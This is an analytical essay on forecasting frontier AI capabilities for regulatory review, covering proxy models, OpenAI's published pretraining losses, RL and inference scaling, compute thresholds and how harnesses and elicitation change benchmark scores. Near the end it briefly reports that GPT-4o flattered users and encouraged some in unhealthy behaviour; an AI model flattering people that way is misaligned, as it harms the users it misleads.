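The fine-tuning method mentioned earlier, which makes an ability appear in smaller models, comes from *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by Snell, Wallace and colleagues. They fine-tuned models of several sizes on different numbers of examples of a task and measured how much each number of examples lowered the size at which the ability appears. They fitted a curve to these shifts and extrapolated it to models that see only a few examples in their prompt, to predict the size at which an ordinary model would acquire the ability. They tested this on four standard benchmarks, including school mathematics, and in some cases correctly predicted whether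 models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

This method suits a reviewer better than most because it can provide evidence about tasks the small models fail. It still needs good training examples, so a developer would have to collect successful attacks and train its proxies on them, which is itself a little dangerous.

In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues made some of the most accurate published predictions. They grouped benchmark questions by difficulty, extrapolated only from the groups on which small models improved in a regular way, and converted the result into a score for the whole benchmark. Their predictions for a 70-billion-parameter model were off by an average of 1.36 per cent across eight benchmarks.

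The method would be useful to a developer planning its budget, but a safety reviewer should note that it sets aside the questions on which small models show no progress and infers the overall score from the rest. This works when those questions are a modest part of an ordinary test, but they might make up nearly all of a test of dangerous abilities.

A 2025 study of mathematics problems by another group under Schaeffer found that proxies need about 1/100 of the target's compute, though it has the same difficulty with tasks the proxies never solve. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves that predicted four abilities others had called emergent, but the curves started from the finished model's scores on easier tests. These results show that researchers can forecast average scores on familiar benchmarks quite well from nearby models. There is much less evidence that they can forecast a rare ability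 that no proxy has.

### OpenAI's published losses

The other approach is to skip individual tasks and ask whether loss tracks ability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) by Du, Zeng and colleagues found that models with the same loss got similar scores even when their sizes and amounts of training data differed. On some tasks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell below a particular level, even with smoother scoring. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) by Huang, Zhang and colleagues compared about 30 public models and found a nearly linear relation between how well a model predicts text and its average score on 12 benchmarks. But many relations look linear over a short range, and an average could conceal a jump on any one benchmark.

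OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made a broader version of this claim on 22 November 2026. He published the log-perplexity (the loss) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, figures that companies usually keep secret. A base model has been pretrained but not post-trained. OpenAI measured every model's loss on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

| Loss | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw |
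|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2.0 | Unknown |

Models went from holding a conversation to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, all within what looks like a tiny change in loss. At a loss of 0.99, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 per cent, on a geometric average. At 0.76, the figure is about 47 per cent.

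Open mathematics problems are an all-or-nothing test. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* describes how OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year. After it switched to a model at about 0.76, answers began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. The earlier failures gave little warning of this, because nobody knows the intermediate steps of an open problem well enough to give partial credit.

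Pachocki says it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at those levels. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. OpenAI matched abilities to losses afterwards, so the table doesn't show why the abilities appeared. Post-training and tools also improved during the same years, so lower loss may not be the only cause.

He also lists limits of the measure. Companies are hard to compare, the measure misses gains made outside pretraining, its floor is unknown, and perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. The last limit is the most serious for a reviewer, and more openness between companies would not remove it. Measuring perplexity on code adds to the problem. Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki concedes code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2. Code is presumably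 a fair guide to hacking ability, but there is no particular reason to expect a model's fit to OpenAI's software to track what it knows about viruses.

### What critics made of the curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI published, excluding an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, and at the later rate less than five months. A regulator that had scheduled its reviews using the earlier rate would have been badly late.

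Critics disagree about what caused the change. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this account, the steep part of the curve mostly reflects OpenAI catching up, and the METR post should have treated that as the default explanation. OpenAI's account is partly compatible with this. According to Free Press Journal, the company mainly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly credits automation.

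If gw is right, the rapid fall might not last. But a reviewer in 2025 would have needed to know that OpenAI had a backlog of unused improvements, and only OpenAI could have told them.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, collected other responses, including the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set makes such errors more likely. For example, if later models trained on newer company code that resembled the held-out code, their loss on the held-out code could fall faster than their general ability rose.

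OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that makes fewer, longer tokens tends to raise the loss per token, since each token is harder to guess. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat stretch of the curve may hide some progress, which would make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Both can be right, because perplexity can be worth tracking even when nobody knows which abilities will appear at each level. Google DeepMind researchers made a narrower objection, reported by PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

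Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no other laboratory has published comparable figures. Mowshowitz would like them all to publish such figures, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. Those comparisons would be enough for a licensing body to start with, because a reviewer mostly needs to know how a planned model compares with its predecessors.

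### What a loss forecast can support

A loss forecast is good evidence that a planned model's abilities will stay within the range of models already tested. If a developer forecasts a loss of 0.80, and it has already trained and tested a model at 0.78 on similar data, pretraining probably won't give the new model any surprising abilities. This version of the comparison argument needs a margin for error, and it doesn't cover gains from later training.

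The forecast also helps decide when to test. A reviewer could require the developer to stop and test at each loss that no earlier model has reached, regardless of how much compute the run has used. If the actual loss drops well below the forecast during the run, the developer misunderstands its own methods, which is a good reason to pause.

A loss forecast gives almost no support to the claim that a model with a predicted loss of 0.70 will lack a particular ability. OpenAI has the best data on this question and says it doesn't know. The developer has to supplement the loss forecast with forecasts of performance on specific tasks, and the accuracy of these depends on how close the proxy runs are to the full training run.

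Suppose the planned model will reach a loss of 0.70. Hoffmann's constants give a rough estimate of the proxies' losses, though they come from different test data. They imply that a proxy with 1/100 of the compute would have about twice as much loss above the floor as the planned model. Nobody knows OpenAI's floor, so the table uses two assumed values.

| Proxy's share of the compute | Loss if the floor is 0.50 | Loss if the floor is 0.60 |
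|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The full run | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With the lower floor, a proxy at 1/100 of the compute would be about as good at prediction as GPT-4, which did not have the hacking or mathematical abilities that came later. A developer would be trying to predict two sets of unexpected abilities at once. With the higher floor, the proxy would only just reach the level where the first of those abilities appeared.

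A proxy trained with a quarter of the compute, the smallest from which Snell and colleagues could make predictions, would be a much better guide. But it would cost about a quarter as much as the full run, and it would already be beyond the level at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems, so a regulator would want a safety case for it too. For runs at the frontier, cheap and safe proxies are therefore probably too weak to reveal the abilities that matter, while informative proxies are themselves frontier models. Developers further behind have an easier time because others have already explored the range they are entering.

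### What would count as success

OpenAI could test such predictions now at little expense, if it still has the weights of its older models. Using only models with a loss of 0.91 or higher, it could measure the probability they give to working exploits and correct proofs, then check whether the trends predict the abilities that appeared below 0.80. Because the testers would know the answer in advance, they might choose measures that fit it. A success would therefore be only weak evidence that the method works, but a failure would cast serious doubt on forecasts for the next range of loss.

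A convincing result would require the developer to make a prediction before a large run. The developer would name a dangerous ability that none of its proxies has, with each proxy trained on no more than 1/100 of the planned compute. It would give the regulator an upper bound on the finished model's success rate, stating the number of attempts and the tools allowed. Independent evaluators would then test the model as hard as they could. The prediction would also need some chance of being wrong. For example, a bound of 90 per cent would be uninformative for a task that the model completes 5 per cent of the time.

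Even ten correct bounds in a row would not establish a developer's claim that its bounds hold 95 per cent of the time, because a method whose bounds hold only 80 per cent of the time would get ten in a row about one time in nine. Developers train few frontier models, so they would have to make predictions for many abilities in each training run, and those predictions would tend to fail together. At least some of the predictions should be that an ability *will* appear, because a forecaster who always predicts that abilities won't appear will look accurate until a dangerous one does.

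Even an excellent record of predictions would cover only the abilities that somebody thought to name. Pachocki says developers may not be testing for whatever appears next, so a reviewer who approves a run towards a loss of 0.70 should set aside time and money for open-ended testing at the first checkpoint with a lower loss than any earlier model.

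## Whether forecasts survive a change in training method

Testing models each time the loss reaches a new low would still miss abilities that don't show up in the loss. Developers have added many such abilities since late 2024 by training models to reason at length before answering. The loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number, rose from about 126 to about 152, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

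### Why a curve belongs to its recipe

A scaling law contains only the quantities that researchers varied when they fitted it, usually model size, data and compute. Its constants reflect everything else about the training, including the mix of text and the design of the network, and stay accurate as long as the developer doesn't change those things. A modest improvement shifts the constants, as Chinchilla's training recipe did. A bigger change introduces a quantity that the formula left out because it had hardly varied before. Until 2024, for example, forecasters had little reason to include a term for how much compute a model would use to answer each question.

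A forecast based on one training method can stay accurate for that method but be too low for models trained with a newer one. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, forecasts GPT-4.5's benchmark scores from the relation between pretraining compute and scores in eight Llama 3 models. Meta released those models within eight months, so their training methods probably differed little. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, matched the forecast or slightly beat it. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months earlier, scores about 5 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Epoch's index, so a forecast from the same relation would have been too low for OpenAI's best model that winter.

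### What reasoning models added

To make a reasoning model, a developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of thought before each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. After training, the model also writes much more for each question, so each answer takes more computation, usually called inference compute.

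In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord used charts released by OpenAI to try to separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer chains of thought. RL improved o1's scores even when the chain of thought stayed the same length, but most of the gain came from chains about 30 times longer, which the model could use productively only after RL. He estimates that this RL added about 1 per cent to the cost of training, while the best results required answers that were each about 30 times more expensive.

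Neither effect appears in the pretraining loss, because developers measure it on the base model, before RL starts, and don't let the model reason before it predicts each token. A developer could have forecast the loss of o1's base model perfectly without learning anything about what RL would add.

Different kinds of compute also improve performance at different rates. On AIME, a mathematics competition test, a hundredfold increase in inference compute typically raises a score from 20 to 80 per cent. Ord calculates that the same rise would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Each GPT generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Ord estimates that matching the gain from one generation to the next would take about 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the RL compute.

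RL is inefficient partly because it gives the model little to learn from. Early in pretraining, a model can gain up to 16 bits of information from each token, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. In RL, a pass or fail mark provides at most one bit for an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile because developers started with so little of it. If training o1 took 1.01 times as much compute as training its base model, using ten times as much RL for o3 would have raised that only to 1.1 times. By July 2025 xAI had indicated that RL for Grok 4 used as much compute as pretraining. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, so Ord expected that gains from RL would soon require much more compute.

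His figures are rough. He read the slopes from charts whose compute axes had no numbers, and nearly all the data come from one company. The small starting base matters most to a reviewer. The largest change in method in years began when RL used about a hundredth of training compute, so anyone watching only the total would have seen nothing unusual.

### How far the trend moved

The best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete shows a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024.

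A forecaster in April 2024 would have started from GPT-4 Turbo, which scored about 127. Assuming gains of 8 points a year, they would have predicted a score of about 138 for the best model in August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month and scored 150. The forecast would have been 12 points too low, equal to a year and a half of progress at the old rate.

Epoch AI's estimated break comes five months before o1-preview, the first reasoning model in its table, so the date does not quite fit the explanation. Epoch says only that the two roughly coincide. It also acknowledges that a method that looks for a single break may misdescribe a gradual speed-up. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that the index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions, much as IQ points do, so "90 per cent faster" partly depends on the choice of scale.

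Epoch AI ran a stricter test in April 2026, reported in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability, using only the earlier data each time, and checked which curves best predicted the following six months. On three of the measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

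The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Epoch suggests that RL training has not focused on such conditions, but it has only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch also can't separate the effects of RL and longer thinking on the speed-up, because developers increased both over the same few months.

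The three measures that did speed up are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Hacking is similar, because a computer can test whether an exploit works, but checking advice on growing a pathogen takes a laboratory. A new RL method is therefore probably more likely to make a forecast of cyber ability wrong than one of biological ability, and a reviewer should want a larger margin for the cyber forecast.

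### A threshold that ranks models backwards

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch's researchers estimate that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In their illustrative example, a developer could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training. They warn that the ratio depends on the benchmark and that their estimate rests on limited data.

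OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, but Epoch thinks the company did not have enough time, experimental compute or good post-training data, and was under pressure from rivals. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining compute to continue the earlier trend.

The table below applies Epoch's ratio to four invented cases and a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

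| Model | Pretraining | Post-training, including RL | Above 10²⁶? | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: trained the old way | 2×10²⁶ | 2×10²⁴ | Yes | Reference |
| B: trained to reason | 2×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁴ | No | Same as A |
| C: B with ten times the RL | 2×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | No | As if B thought three times longer |
| D: C, thinking 30 times longer | 2×10²⁵ | 2×10²⁵ | No | Highest |

The threshold covers only one model, which is no more worrying than the others. Counting RL in the total, as California's law does, still leaves C below the threshold, at 4×10²⁵. A threshold of 10²⁵, like Europe's, would cover all four models, but it also covers GPT-4, which is far weaker than today's models.

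Two of these errors may shrink. Epoch expected RL to grow until it took up a large part of the training budget, after which developers would have to increase total training compute to keep improving their models. Total training compute would then again become a better guide to ability. It would still not account for thinking time, since D's training is identical to C's. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord argued that rapid growth in the compute models use after release would derail regulation based on training compute.

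### Curves for the new method

Forecasters can reply that a new method soon acquires a scaling law of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, provide the best evidence for this. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL experiments, mostly in mathematics, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems kept out of training, and C is the RL compute. R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000.

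RL can therefore be predictable, but these forecasts rely on data from the early part of the run they predict, which a reviewer asked to approve the run in advance would not have. They also extrapolate only two- to threefold, compared with a thousandfold in OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's programming scores.

The ceiling also depends on details of the training recipe. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, while identical runs differed by only about 0.02. Few developers would consider a different precision setting a new training method. The same change made little difference in the researchers' final recipe, so its effect depends on the developer's other choices.

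A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which never levels off. Both fitted the early training almost perfectly. When the researchers nearly doubled the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

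A hypothetical example illustrates how much this matters over a longer range. It compares an S-curve that starts at 20 per cent and has a ceiling of 60 per cent with a straight line through three of the curve's points.

| Compute, relative to the largest run in the fit | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 52% | 53% |
| 10 | 58% | 69% |
| 100 | 60% | 91% |

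A twofold test can't distinguish the two here, but at a hundredfold, one model is nearly reliable at the task while the other fails four times in ten.

Cheng and colleagues found that forecasts held up well in mathematics but were brittle for coding and planning. They gave the same mathematics training to a Qwen model and a Gemma model, and on many tasks outside mathematics one model improved while the other got worse. A developer that changes its base model therefore can't assume that RL will have the same side effects.

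Other researchers have managed longer extrapolations in simpler settings. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers agents learning to play in two game-like environments, and its laws predicted runs with up to 100 times the compute. A rating based on comparisons between agents, like the Elo rating in chess, was a much better basis for forecasting than the average score, which worked poorly. Even so, in one of the environments, the best model size for a given amount of compute went up and down as compute grew.

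### What a reviewer could require

A regulator could limit approval to training methods that already have a fitted curve. This rule would have little effect on a developer well behind the frontier, since others have published curves for the methods it uses. A leading developer would have to wait for someone to study each new method before using it. "The same method" would also be hard to define, as the precision setting shows.

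A milder requirement is to do proxy runs of the new method. OpenAI's first RL gains needed very little compute, so a small test in 2024 could have warned a reviewer that large gains were coming. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is also fairly encouraging about small proxies. It found that pretraining scaling laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if researchers tune each one rigorously, though it advises care in extrapolating.

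RL proxies can still mislead, usually by making a method look too weak. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, larger batches and longer chains of thought looked worse at first but had higher ceilings. The larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth as much RL compute. A reviewer should ask for proxies of at least two sizes, and for runs long enough to show the performance curve bending.

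After pretraining, the reviewer can also have testers sample the base model many times to see what it can occasionally do. If RL only made rare successes more common, this would show most of what the model could do after RL. Cheng and colleagues' results partly support that view. On mathematics, RL usually raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, though, RL raised that share from 34 to 51 per cent for the Qwen model, so heavy sampling of the base model would have missed a good part of the later ability.

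The plan could also list pretraining, RL and inference compute separately, which would have exposed models B, C and D in the table. The reviewer would need a way to convert between the columns. Ord's rates are the obvious starting point, but they come from a few benchmarks and apply only to a particular stage of RL's growth. Developers can also blur the line between the columns. Epoch asks whether the compute total for a small model trained on text written by a larger one should include the larger one's compute. Pachocki questioned in 2025 whether pretraining and RL should count as separate stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence that AI models*.

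The separate count should also cover tests. A forecast that a model will manage 17-hour tasks means little unless it includes how many tokens the model may use on each task.

Finally, the regulator could give every forecast an expiry date and end it early if the training method changes. A new method would already be a material change to the declared plan, but an expiry date also covers methods that others invent after approval. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a LessWrong post, estimates that the length of tasks models can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. If a reviewer had checked a forecast against the slower rate just before growth sped up, a twofold margin would have lasted about seven months. Six months seems a reasonable first guess for how long a forecast should remain valid, though a sudden jump like the one Epoch found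 could use up the margin sooner.

The expiry date is the easiest of these rules to apply and probably the one to adopt first. But a forecast may expire during a large training run, and the developer would then have to renew it using the run's checkpoints and any new proxies.

### Whether methods will change faster

How long a forecast should last depends on how often training methods will change, and people disagree about whether AI systems will speed this up. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025) argues that they will, because each past advance, such as training on chains of thought, took human researchers a great deal of effort and many dead ends. Anything that makes research easier should therefore bring the next advance sooner.

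OpenAI is planning for something like this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, the company was aiming in March 2026 for a system by September that could take on research tasks of a few days, and a full "AI Researcher" by March 2028. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said AI could do in a weekend experiments that had once taken him a week of coding, but that he would not let it "design the whole thing". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction in his newsletter Import AI. He is very confident that AI will keep improving at engineering, but sees little evidence that it can produce the kind of insight that changes a field.

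This distinction helps those who expect long-run trends to hold when methods change. They can argue that past inventions produced the trend, so it already accounts for the next one. The LessWrong post on METR's measurements predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once RL uses a sizeable share of compute. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes a possible middle case in which automated research speeds up progress within the present kind of AI and changes little else. A reviewer could account for that by using a steeper trend.

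Extrapolating a trend, however, works only while inventions keep arriving at roughly the old rate and size, and automated research might change that. The trend also did not hold when reasoning models arrived in 2024 and the pace on Epoch's index nearly doubled. But one break in several years is weak evidence that many will follow.

The expected slowdown is the easiest part to check. If growth in task length is back to about threefold a year by the end of 2027, the people who trust trends will have made a risky prediction correctly. Globaia reports that METR already flags its measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, so METR would need longer tasks to detect the slowdown. Globaia also reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had about doubled by October 2026. That is evidence of speed, but it doesn't show whether the company's methods were changing faster or its engineers were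 getting more done.

Developers could supply better evidence from their own records. Each could log every change of method that improved training efficiency by, say, more than 20 per cent, with the date and whether a person or an AI system proposed it. If the gaps between entries shrink as AI systems do more of the research, forecasts will need to expire sooner. Developers could also file a fitted curve with the regulator every three months and leave each one unchanged as new models arrive. If the errors stayed within the margin through several changes of method, that would support the trend view. If the forecasts were repeatedly too low, the reviewer would have been approving models stronger than forecast.

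## How much a model gains after training

A forecast can be right about a model on the day its training ends and still be too low a year later, because people keep finding ways to get more out of the same weights. They can:

- write better prompts, for instance by adding worked examples
- give the model tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code
- improve the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that feeds text to the model, carries out the actions it chooses and decides what it gets to remember
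- let the model try many times and keep the best answer
- let it use more computation on each answer
- fine-tune it on examples of the task.

Developers make some of these improvements before release, and their customers make more. Anyone who steals the weights or downloads them from an open release can make all of them. The case for approval therefore has to cover the model as people will later use it, including people who set out to improve it.

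### Converting gains into training compute

These gains are hard to compare because they show up on different tests. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures each method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40 per cent on a test, or 55 per cent with a calculator. If a model from the same family would need 5×10²⁴ FLOP to reach 55 per cent without the calculator, the calculator's gain is 5 on that test.

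Most of the methods they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some had a gain of more than 20.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions, but none on translation | Unchanged |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on several tests | Up to 10 times higher |
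| Training a copy of the model to pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26 on school mathematics | 200 times higher |
| Running the model as an agent that explores many courses of action | More than 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 on science tests, more than 67 on hard mathematics | Unchanged |

The fine-tuning usually used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. For a model like GPT-4, whose training compute cost an estimated $50 million, those shares come to $500,000 and $5,000. A regulator watching for large training runs would not notice spending on that scale.

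Extra attempts can also substitute for training. A small version of AlphaCode, a model that writes programs, did better with a million attempts per problem than a version trained with about 100 times the compute did with a thousand. This works for programs, and would work for exploits, because a computer can test each attempt and discard the failures.

Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single figure. They took the results from other people's papers, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method looks best. The gain also becomes meaningless when extra training barely helps on a test. One of their estimates for mathematics was 1.2 million, which they consider implausible. For many agents they could not calculate a gain, because a model without the scaffold can't attempt the task. This gap matters because reviewers will often be worried about agents.

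A reviewer shouldn't add these gains to a 2026 forecast without checking whether the forecast already includes them. Developers now routinely train models to reason step by step and use tools. If a developer measured its proxies with those methods, the forecast already includes the gains, and another fivefold gain would have to come from something new. A reviewer also shouldn't multiply the gains in the table by each other, since Davidson and colleagues expect diminishing returns when people combine methods.

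### What later measurements found

METR (2024) measured how much a model could still gain after its developer's post-training. It ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, including programming, research questions and repairs to computer servers. The base model, run as a simple agent, completed about 5 per cent. After OpenAI's post-training, the same agent setup completed about 30 per cent, a gain about as large as that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a system for choosing between eight possible actions. This raised the rate to 38 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

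A developer that measured its proxies before any post-training could therefore start its curve a model generation too low. But a competently trained model seems harder to improve quickly. METR warned that this result was inconclusive because METR had limited access to the model and the tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities.

A later comparison points the same way. Claude Code and Codex are programming products that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product clearly outperformed METR's general-purpose scaffolds, judged by the length of task that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7 per cent of statistical resamplings, and Codex did so in only 14.5 per cent. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed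 its result. Part of the explanation may be that companies design these products for work alongside a person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering further help, though no user was present.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found much larger differences. He ran five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for AI assistants. The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's scores differed by only about 4 to 6 points. Within the Claude family, the strongest model gained the most on the harder tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold.

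He ran the models with their reasoning mode switched off, so a scaffold that made them plan may have replaced reasoning they would normally do themselves. His simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two. Both are good reasons to doubt that 28 points is typical, but the result is still evidence against assuming that the problem will disappear as models improve.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

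ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. On a single day in September 2026, the organisation that runs it published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to what each harness let the model retain. With the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that Astra could keep using earlier work.

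The two headline scores also used different reasoning settings, "max" for the 62.7 and "high" for the 99.9. With both at "max", the second score was 98.6 per cent. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 35.2 per cent on the Standard harness and 96.7 on the other, so the model's memory mattered far more than the amount of reasoning it did for each move. At "max", the run on the other harness also cost less, about $17,000 against $26,000 on the Standard harness.

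OpenAI had found the same effect in an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. These are OpenAI's own figures, but the explanation fits what happened with Astra.

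ARC Prize sensibly uses the Standard harness to compare companies on equal terms. A safety reviewer should use the higher score, because the reviewer wants to know what the model can do when someone sets it up well. A developer could truthfully report the lower score in an application, so the reviewer has to specify the harness.

A comparison with a model already in use is just as vulnerable to differences in harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison gives a gap of 92 points, but the gap is 55 points when both models use the Standard harness.

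### What happens to the 40-hour argument

At the invented developer's rate of one doubling for each threefold rise in effective compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would take its forecast from 17 hours to about 47, past the threshold of 40:

17 hours × 2^(ln 5 / ln 3) ≈ 47 hours

A gain of 20 would bring it to about 113 hours. The argument that previously passed now fails in both cases. The developer's twofold margin covers a gain of only 3, and the forecast reaches the threshold at a gain of about 3.8. The margin also has to cover errors in the forecast, so not all of it is available for later improvements.

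The forecast also depends on its starting point, the developer's current model, which could complete 2-hour tasks. If better elicitation would have shown that this model could already complete 4-hour tasks, the forecast doubles to 34 hours, even without any new techniques. Such a gap is quite possible. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33 per cent of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2 per cent with strong elicitation.

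Poor elicitation can also distort the slope of the curve. Davidson and colleagues noticed that larger models often benefit more from these methods, and that small models may not benefit at all. Measurements on small proxies would then miss some of the growth. Suppose a developer measures that task length doubles with each threefold rise in effective compute, but with good elicitation it would grow 2.4-fold. Starting from the same 2 hours, the developer would forecast about 17 hours when the forecast should have been about 30. The error grows with the gap in effective compute between the proxies and the planned model.

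### Why tests give only a lower bound

A model's success on a test proves that it has the ability, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to succeed. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al.), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, therefore describes the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst the model could do. It concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed how readily GPT-4o flattered its users, which led it to encourage some of them in unhealthy behaviour.

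Testers can raise the lower bound. Bengio and colleagues mention testing versions of a model that haven't been trained to refuse requests, giving models tools, and slightly changing their weights or internal activity. These methods don't produce a confident estimate of the worst case.

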